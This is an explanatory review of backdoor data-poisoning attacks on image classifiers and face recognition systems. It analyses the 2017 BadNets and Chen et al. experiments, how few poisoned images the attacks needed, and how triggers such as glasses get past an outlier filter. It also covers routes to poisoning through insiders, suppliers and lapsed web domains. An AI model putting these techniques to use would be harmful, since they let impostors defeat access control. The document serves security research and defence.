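# Backdoor key attacks on image classifiers and face recognition, and how few poisoned samples they need

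## How a backdoor is planted and how a face recognition system decides

A backdoor attack on an image recognition model plants a hidden rule in the model during training. When an image carries a certain mark, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. It handles all other images normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard example, a company that has replaced its badge readers with face recognition. A camera photographs whoever walks up, a neural network identifies the person, and the door opens if that person has permission. Suppose a senior manager may enter most rooms. A stranger walks up wearing a particular pair of reading glasses, sold in ordinary shops, and the network identifies the stranger as the manager. The door stays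 closed to the stranger without the glasses, and to a visitor wearing a different pair. The network still recognises the real manager and the rest of the staff as well as before.

### How the rule gets into the model

The network learns such a rule from its training examples, without anyone programming it in. In supervised training, developers collect images, label each one (here with the name of the person shown), and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A loss function measures the mismatch on each image. The loss is small when the network gives the image's label a high probability and large when it gives the label a low one. Training lowers the average loss in small steps over many passes through the data. The labels are the algorithm's only information about who the people are, so if a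 label is wrong, the algorithm fits the network to the wrong label.

In backdoor poisoning, the attacker picks a target label (the manager's name) and a trigger (the glasses), then prepares *n* poisoned samples. These are photographs of various other people wearing the glasses, each labeled with the manager's name. The developers train the network as usual on their own images plus these *n* samples. Later, a person puts on the glasses in front of the camera.

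The people in the poisoned photographs need not have worn anything, since an attacker can paste the trigger in digitally. If *x* is the original image, *T* the trigger and *M* a mask that is 1 where the trigger sits and 0 elsewhere, the poisoned image is

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·(α·T + (1 − α)·x)

where α sets how opaque the trigger is. A trigger that covers a limited area, such as glasses or a sticker, is a patch. One that spreads over the whole image, such as a faint wave pattern, is diffuse. At a real door the attacker does not control the digital image, only what stands in front of the lens, and so the trigger has to be an object.

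Researchers judge a backdoor attack by its success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that get the result the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues count a success only when the network gives the target label a probability above 0.85. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack should leave it unchanged, because a drop would make the developers suspicious.

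The poisoned samples above are dirty-label, because a person inspecting one would see a stranger's face labeled with the manager's name. In clean-label poisoning, the label matches the picture. The attacker adds the trigger to photographs of the manager and leaves the name unchanged, hoping the network will learn to treat the glasses as a sign of the manager. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that clean-label poisoning usually needs more poisoned samples but doesn't require the attacker to control the labels.

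### Why one network can learn both tasks

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, write the loss on a poisoned training set as the sum of a clean task and a backdoor task:

L = E<sub>clean</sub>[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E<sub>poisoned</sub>[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here ℓ is the loss on a single image, *f(x)* the network's answer, *y* the label, and E an average over the clean or the poisoned part of the data. The formula leaves the sizes of the two parts implicit. Ordinary training treats every image alike, so if poisoned samples make up a fraction ρ of the set, the quantity that training lowers is

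L = (1 − ρ)·L<sub>clean</sub> + ρ·L<sub>backdoor</sub>

One network can make both terms small because they rarely conflict. They would conflict if the clean data held many photographs of other people in these same glasses under their correct names, since nearly identical pictures would then have contradictory labels. If the glasses are unusual, there are few such photographs or none. The network can then learn, in effect, to go by the face unless those glasses are present. This exception barely increases the clean term, and a large network has enough spare parameters to encode it.

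The exception is also easy to learn, because the network can rely on a single fixed pattern that always comes with the same label, rather than the many subtle cues it needs to tell a thousand faces apart. Li and colleagues tested nine attacks by training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a tenth of the images poisoned. In every case the loss on the poisoned images fell faster than the loss on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was close to zero after two passes through the data. But a tenth is a large fraction, and these results don't show whether a network learns the exception at all when ρ is one in ten thousand and the second term contributes almost nothing to the sum.

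*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also describes one network learning two tasks, but its attacker has altered the training code. The malicious code computes a separate loss for each task and calculates their weights during training. An attacker who can only add images to the data can't set these weights directly. The weight on the backdoor task is then the poisoned images' share of the data, which depends on the total used as the denominator.

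### Three ways to count a few images

The *poison count* is the number of poisoned samples, *n* above. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines the *poisoning rate* as *n* divided by the size of the training set. The *target-class share* is *n* divided by the number of training images that carry the target label, including the poisoned ones.

Take a made-up data set of 100,000 photographs of 1,000 people, 100 of each, and add 50 poisoned samples under the manager's name. The poisoning rate is 50 in 100,050, or 0.05%, which sounds like nothing. But the manager's class now holds 150 images, and a third of them show somebody else in glasses. Enlarging the data set changes these figures in different ways, depending on whether it gains people or gains photographs of each person:

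| Data set before poisoning | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Target-class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 images, 1,000 people | 50 | 0.05% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 images, 10,000 people | 50 | 0.005% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 images, 1,000 people | 50 | 0.005% | 4.8% |

The best-known result in the field, about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, gives the count and the rate and leaves the share open.

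For clean-label attacks, the rate can mislead even more, because the poisoned images all come from the target class but the rate is calculated as a share of the entire training set. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) follows this usual convention. In the first data set of the table, a clean-label rate of 0.1% would mean that the attacker had altered every photograph of the manager, so no higher rate is possible there.

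The training procedure also matters. When some people have far more photographs than others, developers often draw the same number from each class on every pass. Chen and colleagues drew 90 per person. The effect of the poison then depends on the target-class share, which is the fraction of the manager's 90 draws that are poisoned (on average 30 of them in the example above), regardless of the size of the other classes.

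### Who could do it

Chen and colleagues consider an insider at a company whose own team collects and labels photographs. One dishonest or compromised member of the team adds a few images, or a few tens, to the training data. This person doesn't need to know the network's design, its weights or the rest of the training data, but can add only a small number of images before a colleague becomes suspicious.

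An outsider could contribute data through the web. Many large image collections are distributed only as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Domain names lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what its old addresses deliver. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of these collections a buyer could control, using domains for sale in August 2022. Three of the collections contain faces, mostly of celebrities. For $1,000, a buyer could have taken control of at least 0.17% of the images in VGG Face, 0.61% in FaceScrub and 0.32% in PubFig, or roughly 4,400, 600 and 190 photographs. FaceScrub and PubFig publish checksums that would expose a swapped image, but nearly all the download tools ignore them.

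That is more than 50 images in each case, but the comparison makes the attack look easier than it is. The list fixes which celebrity's name goes with each address, so an attacker could only put poisoned pictures under the names attached to the lapsed domains, and the 190 may be spread thinly over many people. Those people will not include a company's staff. An attacker could use this route to poison the general-purpose models that suppliers train on celebrity faces, but it would affect the system at a company's door only indirectly. Carlini and colleagues altered no images themselves. They looked for signs that somebody else had tampered with two larger collections of general pictures and found none.

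A supplier has the most freedom to plant a backdoor. Companies buy labelled data, pay others to train models and start from weights that someone else has published. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete face recognition systems, names all three practices as sources of the threat. A supplier of data still has to get images past the customer, but a supplier of finished models can poison as much of the training set as it likes, change the training code, or edit the weights directly without any poisoned images. NIST classes an attacker's control of the model and its parameters as model poisoning, separate from data poisoning. The minimum number of poisoned images hardly matters to an attacker with that kind of access, but it does matter to the insider and the outside contributor, who have to hide their images among other people's.

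NIST remarks that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. At a door with face recognition, someone controls the test data by showing up in the glasses that trigger the backdoor. That person need not be the one who tampered with the training photographs.

### Glasses that work without a backdoor

Glasses had already fooled face recognition models that nobody had tampered with. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames with a computed pattern of colours and wore them in front of a camera. They explicitly assume that the attacker acts after training and cannot alter the training data. In the main experiments, the attacker has full knowledge of the network's design and weights, and uses it to search for a small change to the image that moves the network's output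 towards a chosen person. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example.

The success rate depended heavily on who was posing as whom. The classifier identified one wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time, and another as the actor Clive Owen 16.13% of the time.

An adversarial example exploits errors that a network makes even when its training data is clean, and the attacker has to compute new eyeglass frames for each wearer. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that an ordinary pair of shop-bought glasses can act as the trigger, and anyone who knows which pair to buy can use it. Retraining from scratch on clean data removes the backdoor, but the retrained network would still be vulnerable to newly computed adversarial frames.

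### Naming a face and comparing two faces

The network that controls the door in Chen and colleagues' example is a closed-set classifier. It has one output for each person on a fixed list, converts the outputs into probabilities and picks the highest. It may also return "not sure" if the highest probability is below a threshold. A backdoor in this design is easy to picture because the manager's name is one of the labels in the training data, so the attacker can target it. The design is awkward to use at a real workplace because adding an employee requires retraining at least the last layer of the network. A stranger also has no label, so the network divides the probability among the people on the list.

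Modern systems mostly compare faces instead, and Le Roux and colleagues criticise earlier backdoor research for largely ignoring this. To compare faces, a network called a feature extractor turns each one into a list of numbers. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the field calls this list a template, a feature vector or an embedding. It has 512 numbers in the systems that Le Roux and colleagues tested. Training moves embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people apart, using loss functions that penalise the network unless there is a clear gap between different people's embeddings.

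In open-set recognition, the people who later use the door need not appear in the training data. To enrol a new employee, the system captures their face once and stores its embedding *e*₁. When someone comes to the door, the system computes an embedding *e*₂ of their face and compares it with *e*₁. If the distance d(*e*₁, *e*₂) is at most a threshold δ, the system treats the two faces as the same person.

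The choice of δ affects two kinds of error. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* defines the usual measures: the false match rate is how often the system accepts two different people as one, and the false non-match rate is how often it fails to match two images of the same person. A looser threshold raises the false match rate and lowers the false non-match rate.

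The risk of a false match also depends on how many comparisons the system makes. In one-to-one verification, the visitor claims an identity, for instance with a card, and the system checks the face against that one record. In one-to-many identification, the visitor claims no identity, so the system searches everyone enrolled. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 per comparison and 1,000 people are enrolled. Even without a trigger, a stranger's chance of matching somebody rises from 1 in 10,000 with one comparison to nearly 1 in 10 with all 1,000, if the comparisons are independent.

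Open-set recognition removes the attacker's obvious target, because if the manager was never in the training data, there is no label to attach to the poisoned photographs. Researchers have studied two ways around this. In an all-to-one attack, the extractor learns to give every face with the trigger nearly the same embedding. An accomplice on the staff enrols while wearing the trigger, and afterwards anyone who wears it matches the accomplice. (A related attack at enrolment needs no poisoned model.) Success is measured by the false match rate between different people who both wear the trigger. A master face attack needs no accomplice and aims to make one triggered face match many people who enrolled normally. On a closed-set classifier, "all-to-one" means that any face with the trigger gets the one target label, as in Chen and colleagues' door example.

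### From the camera to the decision

The pipeline that Le Roux and colleagues assembled processes a face in several steps before comparing it with stored ones. A detector network first finds faces in a 640 by 640 pixel picture and marks landmarks such as the eyes. Alignment then shifts, turns and scales each face so that the eyes are at fixed positions. An antispoofing (presentation attack detection) network examines a 224 by 224 pixel crop and estimates whether it shows a live person or a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Faces that pass go to the feature extractor as 112 by 112 pixel crops, and the matcher compares the resulting embeddings with the stored ones.

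A trigger aimed at the extractor therefore has to be on or near the face, remain distinct after the system warps and shrinks the image, and pass the antispoofing check. Laboratory studies that feed cropped faces directly into one network test none of these requirements.

The pipeline also gives an attacker more places to plant a backdoor, because the detector, antispoofer and extractor are separate networks. Le Roux and colleagues trained each on a different public data set, using WIDER-Face for the detector, CelebA-Spoof for the antispoofer and MS1MV2 for the extractor. To plant a backdoor in the antispoofer, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of printed or replayed faces and changes their label from "spoof" to "live", so the target label doesn't have to be a person's name.

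## The 2017 experiments: glasses, stickers and fifty images

Two research groups planted backdoors in image classifiers in 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg worked with handwritten digits and road signs in *BadNets*, and Chen and colleagues worked with faces. Their poisoning rates differ about a thousandfold, largely because the groups assumed different kinds of attacker.

The attacker in *BadNets* supplies finished models and has no reason to limit the number of poisoned images. A customer sends the supplier a data set and a network design, gets back the weights, and checks their accuracy on images the supplier has never seen. The supplier can alter anything except the design. Chen and colleagues' attacker is the insider, who has to keep the number of poisoned images small.

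### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that classified them with 99.5% accuracy. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in all the clean images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. To poison the data, they copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained the network on the original and altered images together.

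Gu and colleagues trained networks to misread one particular digit as another whenever the bright pixel was present, and tried all 90 combinations. The least successful attack, which made the network read a 1 as a 5, failed on 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. They also trained a network to read every triggered digit as the next one up. This rule is more complicated because the network still has to recognise the digit to give the wrong answer. The attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images, while the clean error was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of an unpoisoned network. They found filters in the first layer of the poisoned networks that specialised in detecting the trigger.

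The poisoning rates were high. In the longer journal version of *BadNets* (2019), Gu, Liu and colleagues plot results for 10%, 33% and 50%. More poison made the backdoor more reliable and the clean error slightly worse, but 10% was already enough. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, even that rate means 6,000 poisoned images. They tried no lower rate, so we can't tell from the experiment how few would have worked. In some of the attacks they also had to adjust training settings, such as the step size, before the training converged, which someone who only contributes data could not do.

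The road sign experiments used 8,612 American traffic images and a network that first finds the signs in a picture and then classifies them as stop signs, speed limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. Gu and colleagues pasted them digitally onto signs in the training images, scaled to the size of the sign but not tilted to match its angle. They trained the network to classify stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs, and it did so for 90.3% of test images with the square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower.

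BadNets describes the clean accuracy as comparable to that of a network trained without poison. The averages support this, at 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three triggers, against 90.0% for the clean network. But on clean speed limit signs, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the square and to 76.3% with the bomb, so a customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed the problem.

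In a second version of the attack, a triggered sign could get any wrong label. The poisoned network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square, compared with 82.0% for a network trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues give no poisoning rate for the road signs. When Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) repeated this version in *Fine-Pruning*, they added a triggered copy of every training image, so half of the final training set was poisoned.

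Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The journal version describes this as the first real-world demonstration of a BadNet attack. The triggers in the training data were all digitally pasted squares, yet a paper note also worked. This matters for face recognition at doors, where an attacker could wear glasses as the trigger. But one reported photograph of one sign isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

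Developers often download a trained network, keep the layers that process the image and retrain only the final ones for a new task. In their last experiment, Gu and colleagues did this with their poisoned network, trained on American signs, using clean pictures of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The retrained network correctly classified about 61.6% of Swedish signs with the trigger, compared with 70.2% for one built from a clean American-sign network. They then multiplied the weights leading into the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20, which lowered the figure to 45.1% but also somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. This step requires access to the weights, and it made the network err more often without steering it to a chosen label.

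### The face data

Chen and colleagues used YouTube Aligned Faces, a collection of cropped faces from video frames. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They used one part of these for training, another to make poisoned samples, and the last, with 10 images per person, for testing.

Many of the 600,000 images look nearly alike because they are neighbouring frames of video. According to Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces* page, the collection comes from 3,425 clips of 1,595 people, split into frames at 24 per second. The average clip has 181 frames, or less than eight seconds of video, and 591 of the people appear in only one clip. The training and test images of those 591 people come from the same scene, which makes them easier to recognise in the test than they would be in photographs taken on different days.

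The main network was DeepID, a nine-layer face classifier for crops of 47 by 55 pixels. Chen and colleagues trained it from scratch. When trained on clean data, it identified 97.83% of the test images correctly. Any answer that did not exceed the 0.85 threshold counted as "not sure".

### One photograph as the key

Chen and colleagues call the trigger a key and distinguish two types. An instance key is one particular photograph, while a pattern key is something an attacker can add to anybody's photograph, such as a pair of glasses.

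For an instance key, the attacker picks a photograph *k* and makes copies with faint random noise:

x′ = clip(k + δ), with every entry of δ between −5 and 5

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and "clip" keeps the result within that range. A person sees no difference between the copies. The attacker labels them all with the target's name and adds them to the training data.

In each of ten runs, Chen and colleagues chose a random photograph and a random target, then trained the network on data that included five noisy copies of the photograph labelled as the target. They tested it on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. The attack succeeded every time, with the network assigning the target a probability of almost 1. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

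In the five-image attack, the test images differed from the poisoned ones only by invisible noise, so the network only had to memorise a wrong label for one picture. Large networks memorise well, and this one fitted 99.94% of its training images. A visitor in front of a camera produces a new picture each time, with a different pose, expression and light, so the result doesn't show that five poisoned images would let a stranger through a door. Chen and colleagues also tried the instance attack on 50 camera photographs of friends in glasses, using each photograph as the key in turn, and again report 100% success. They don't report whether a second photograph of the same friend would have worked.

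### Patterns as keys

A pattern key has to work on faces the network has never associated with it, so it is closer to what an impostor needs. The simplest version, which Chen and colleagues call blended injection, mixes the pattern *k* into the whole image *x*. The earlier formula for pasting in a trigger then reduces to x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x, so at α = 0.02 the pattern contributes 2% of each pixel's value. The attacker can use a small α in the training data, where someone might inspect the images, and a larger one when using the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random coloured noise. To measure success, they blended the pattern into every face in the clean data set.

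| Pattern | α in training | Poison count | Success at α = 0.1 | Success at α = 0.2 | Success at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.20% | 75.44% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 83.69% | 99.61% | not reported |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
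| Random noise | 0.1 | 577 | 27.96% | 85.92% | 99.87% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |

With 115 poisoned samples, attack success ranged from 1.83% to 97.43%. It rose with more samples and with a stronger pattern at test time. Networks trained on a fainter pattern (lower α) often responded better to a faint one at test time. With 577 samples poisoned with random noise, for example, attacks at α = 0.1 succeeded 27.96% of the time after training at α = 0.1, but only 6.80% after training at α = 0.2.

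A very faint pattern can also work against the attacker by lowering accuracy on clean images. With 1,154 Hello Kitty samples at α = 0.02, clean accuracy fell to 95.59%, the largest drop in this set of experiments. This is probably because images with such a faint pattern are hard to tell from clean ones, so their wrong labels conflict with the right ones.

At α = 0.2, the Hello Kitty cartoon is visible as a watermark over the face, while the noise is hard to notice. An attacker can't use either one at a real door, where the trigger has to be a physical object.

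### Glasses pasted onto faces

Accessory injection restricts the pattern to an object a person could wear. Chen and colleagues took pictures of purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses from the internet and pasted them at full strength, in several sizes, onto the faces in the poisoned samples. With medium glasses of either kind, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate of around 90%, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%. The usually quoted figure of "about 50 images" comes from this result.

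Glasses pasted in at full strength are easy to see in the training data. In the third version, blended accessory injection, the attacker makes them barely visible in the training images by blending them in at α = 0.2, then uses them at full strength when attacking the trained model. An outlier filter that discarded 5% of the training images removed none of these poisoned samples. With medium purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned samples still gave an attack success rate above 90%.

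The black frames worked much less well. Large black frames gave 7.25% with the same number of samples, 57, which Chen and colleagues describe as almost a failure, and medium black frames gave 22.13% with 115. They estimate that the black frames needed ten times as many samples as the purple sunglasses for the same result. With 577 samples, every pair of glasses they tried exceeded 90% at every size.

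They suggest that the purple sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. That is plausible, but the two pairs also differ in colour. Black frames at one-fifth strength may resemble the shadows and ordinary glasses that already appear in clean photographs under the correct names, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of size. The figure of 57 poisoned samples applies to conspicuous glasses, or to faint glasses of a favourable design. An attacker who wants both an inconspicuous object and nearly invisible poison may need hundreds.

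Chen and colleagues also tested whether other glasses would trigger the backdoor. They put different sunglasses and reading glasses on the faces and counted how often the network gave the target label, this time without requiring a probability above 0.85. The rate was 0% in every experiment. The network had therefore not learned to label anyone in glasses as the target, and a passer-by is unlikely to discover the backdoor by chance. The paper shows one wrong pair of each type but doesn't say how many were tried, so it is unclear how closely another pair would have to resemble the original to trigger the backdoor.

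### A network that already knows faces

Few companies train a face network from scratch, so Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities. They left the first 37 layers unchanged and trained only the last one on the poisoned data. This tested whether the attacks still work when the attacker can influence only how the last layer turns the processed face into a name.

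The table gives, for each key, the lowest reported poison count that brought success above 90%.

| Key | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
| Hello Kitty, α = 0.05 in training and 0.2 in testing | 230 (95.70%) | 1,154 (92.70%) |
| Random noise, α = 0.2 in training and 0.5 in testing | 115 (97.43%) | 11 (99.86%) |
| Medium purple sunglasses, full strength | 57 (over 90%) | 230 (93.13%) |
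| Medium purple sunglasses, α = 0.2 in training | 57 (over 90%) | 1,154 (95.12%) |

For the faint sunglasses, VGG-Face needed between ten and twenty times as many samples as DeepID, since 577 samples gave only 85.44%. For random noise, 11 samples were enough for VGG-Face. The noise comparison is a little unfair to DeepID, because Chen and colleagues report no DeepID result for noise with fewer than 115 samples.

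The paper doesn't explain why layers trained on a large body of clean data helped against some keys and not others. The last layer can only use a trigger that the earlier layers pass on to it. Layers trained to recognise celebrities in varied pictures have probably learned to disregard a faint tint around the eyes. Strong noise over the whole face may change their output in much the same way for everybody, and the last layer could then learn to detect that change from a handful of examples.

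### Real glasses on five people

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues used two ordinary items, a pair of red-framed reading glasses and a pair of black sunglasses. They photographed five friends from five angles in each pair, which gave 50 photographs with no digital editing.

For each pair of glasses, the researchers left one friend out of the training data so that they could test the backdoor on someone new to the network. They used the 20 photographs of the other four friends as poisoned samples and tested on the five photographs of the friend they had left out. They also added between 0 and 180 edited samples, made by pasting a picture of the same glasses onto faces from the YouTube data, which brought the total to between 20 and 200 poisoned samples. They report that an attacker generally needs both the real photographs and the edited ones.

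The results varied widely from person to person. With the sunglasses pasted in faintly, 40 poisoned samples were enough for the attack to work on all five photographs of two of the friends. For the other three, it never reached 100%, even with 200 samples. The attack was harder still with the reading glasses. With 80 samples, it worked on at least one of each person's five photographs (20%). An impostor who can turn their head and try again needs only one success, but a system that locks after a failed attempt would stop most impostors of this kind. Some of the successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses.

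Pasting the glasses into the edited samples at full strength improved the results. Even so, the attack's success rate for one friend in the reading glasses reached only 40% with 200 samples on DeepID, compared with 80% with 40 samples on VGG-Face. In the VGG-Face tests with faint glasses, the success rate for another friend in the reading glasses reached 100% with just the 20 real photographs, although 200 samples had not been enough to reach that rate on DeepID. The clean layers gave no extra protection against real glasses, and for some people they made the attack easier.

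These experiments show that ordinary glasses can work as a trigger when worn by a real person the network has never seen. They are less useful for estimating how often this works, because a single photograph shifts a person's success rate by 20 points and the sample of five friends and two pairs of glasses is much smaller than those in later physical trials. If the researchers took all the photographs with the same camera in the same place, the network could also have used the background or lighting as part of the trigger. Photographing the same friends in the same spot with other glasses would help test for this. Chen and colleagues again report 0% for wrong keys, but they don't specify whether they tested them this way.

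### What "50 in 600,000" amounts to

Fifty-seven samples among 600,000 images is a poisoning rate of about 0.0095%, or one image in 10,500. But the network saw some images more often than others. Each epoch, or pass through the data, used 90 draws for each of the 1,283 people, a total of 115,470 images, and Chen and colleagues trained DeepID for 450 epochs.

The paper doesn't give the target-class share, but its figures allow an estimate for a target person with an average number of images:

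- Images per person: 600,000 / 1,283 ≈ 468
- Target-class share: 57 / (468 + 57) ≈ 10.9%
- Poisoned images drawn per epoch: 90 × 10.9% ≈ 9.8
- Poisoned images shown over 450 epochs: 9.8 × 450 ≈ 4,400

On these assumptions, about one in nine pictures shown to the network under the target's name was of somebody else in glasses. Training used such pictures about 4,400 times, or 77 times for each poisoned sample. By the same estimate, the five noisy copies in the instance attack showed the network nearly the same picture about 430 times with the wrong name.

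Even so, only ten of the 115,470 images in an epoch are poisoned, about one in 12,000. The weight of the backdoor term in the loss (ρ in the earlier formula) is therefore less than one ten-thousandth, yet the network learned the exception. At least for a network that trains for hundreds of epochs and a trigger that is easy to see, this answers the question left open by Li and colleagues' experiments, which poisoned a tenth of the data.

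The estimate assumes that the poisoned samples went into the target's pool and that the program drew from the pool at random. Chen and colleagues don't describe this step, and the program may have worked differently. Their poison counts of 11, 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 are 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, rounded down, so they evidently thought of the poison as a share of one epoch. If the program added all 57 samples to every epoch on top of the 90 regular draws, training used poisoned images 25,650 times, and they made up 39% of the target's images.

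The number of clean images of the target matters too. The average of 468 images per person is somewhat too high, because the 600,000 images include those set aside for testing and for making poison. *Neural Cleanse*, a later paper on detecting backdoors, used a version of the same data with 1,283 people and 375,645 training images, or 293 per person. The classes are also very uneven. Some people barely passed the minimum of 100 images, while the longest single clip in the collection has 6,070 frames. The next table repeats the calculation for different targets, again assuming that the program drew the poison from the target's pool.

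| Clean training images of the target | Target-class share of 57 samples | Poisoned images per epoch | Poisoned images shown in 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (the minimum of 100, less 10 for testing) | 39% | 35 | 15,700 |
| 293 (average in *Neural Cleanse*) | 16% | 15 | 6,600 |
| 468 (average of all 600,000 images) | 11% | 10 | 4,400 |
| 6,060 (the longest clip, less 10 for testing) | 0.9% | 0.8 | 380 |

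Chen and colleagues chose their targets at random, didn't report how many images each had, and didn't deliberately vary that number. So it is unknown whether 57 samples would have been enough for a person with thousands of clean images, or whether far fewer would have worked for a person with a hundred.

The one close repetition of the experiment doesn't settle this. Liu and colleagues trained DeepID on the same 1,283 people, with 90 training images each, then added the sunglasses to pictures of 180 of those people and relabelled the pictures as the target. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered test images, with a clean accuracy of 97.8%. They don't report how many pictures of each person they poisoned, but even one per person would have made up two-thirds of the target's class.

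Researchers still use the 2017 attacks as standard tests, often with far more poisoned images than Chen and colleagues needed. *Neural Cleanse* put a small white square on 10% to 20% of the training images, including in its face experiments. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) blends the Hello Kitty picture into its training images. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) tests both a *BadNets* patch and a blended one, at poisoning rates between 5% and 50%.

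## Experiments that vary the number of poisoned images

Chen and colleagues used only 57 poisoned samples, which made up a tiny fraction of the training set but an estimated ninth of the images labeled as the target. The attack's success may have depended on the number of samples, on either of these fractions, or on how often the network processed a poisoned image during training, which happened several thousand times. A single experiment can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to change one quantity while keeping the others fixed, and few have done so. They usually take a fixed set of images, poison more and more of it, and plot the attack success rate, so the count, the poisoning rate and the target-class share all rise together.

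Inconsistent terms make the results harder to compare. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) uses "poison-rate" for the share of the target class that the attacker replaces, and a separate term for the share of the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so the share of the target class is ten times the share of the training set.

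### Sweeps on a fixed data set

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the *BadNets* patch attack on CIFAR-10 with far fewer poisoned images than the original. About 75 dirty-label images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough for a very effective backdoor.

In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) trained a network on about 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to tell trucks from deer. The trigger was a faint striped pattern over the whole image. With no poisoned images, the attack success rate was 5.5%. When they poisoned randomly chosen images, the rate was 21.3% with 10 images, 49.6% with 30, 79.1% with 100, 89.3% with 300 and 95.0% with 1,000. The rate rose steeply and then levelled off, so going from 79.1% to 95.0% took ten times as many images. There was no sharp threshold, so the minimum number depends on how reliable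 the attacker needs the backdoor to be.

The next table sets these results beside the 2017 one. The target-class shares are calculated from the sizes of the classes.

| Experiment | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Target-class share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, faces | 57 | 0.0095% | about 11% (estimate) | around 90% |
| Turner and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 75 | 0.15% | 1.5% | high, varies by class |
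| Hayase and Oh, trucks and deer | 100 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 79.1% |
| Hayase and Oh, trucks and deer | 300 | 3.6% | 7.0% | 89.3% |

The counts differ by a factor of about five, the target-class shares by about seven, and the poisoning rates by nearly 400, so the rate is clearly the worst guide of the three. The networks, triggers and definitions of success also differ, so the table can't show that the count is the best guide.

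The total number of times poisoned images are used in training may also matter. Turner and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 50 images, which is about 100 passes through the data. Their 75 poisoned images would therefore have been used about 7,500 times, compared with an estimated 4,400 times for Chen and colleagues' 57. The two totals are fairly close, but neither group measured the minimum total needed or varied the number of passes while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

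*One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports a success rate of 95.4% with 30 poisoned images among 4,921 face images from PubFig, a poisoning rate of 0.61%. The target person had 90 images, so the poisoned images made up between a quarter and a third of that person's pictures.

Many experiments start with too many poisoned images to find the minimum an attack needs. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of digits or clothing. At the lowest poisoning rate they tried, 5% (400 images), the attack already had success rates between 97% and 100%. On German traffic signs, *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) raised the rate from 1% to 10%. This improved the success rate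 by only 9.64%, so most of the effect was already present at 1%.

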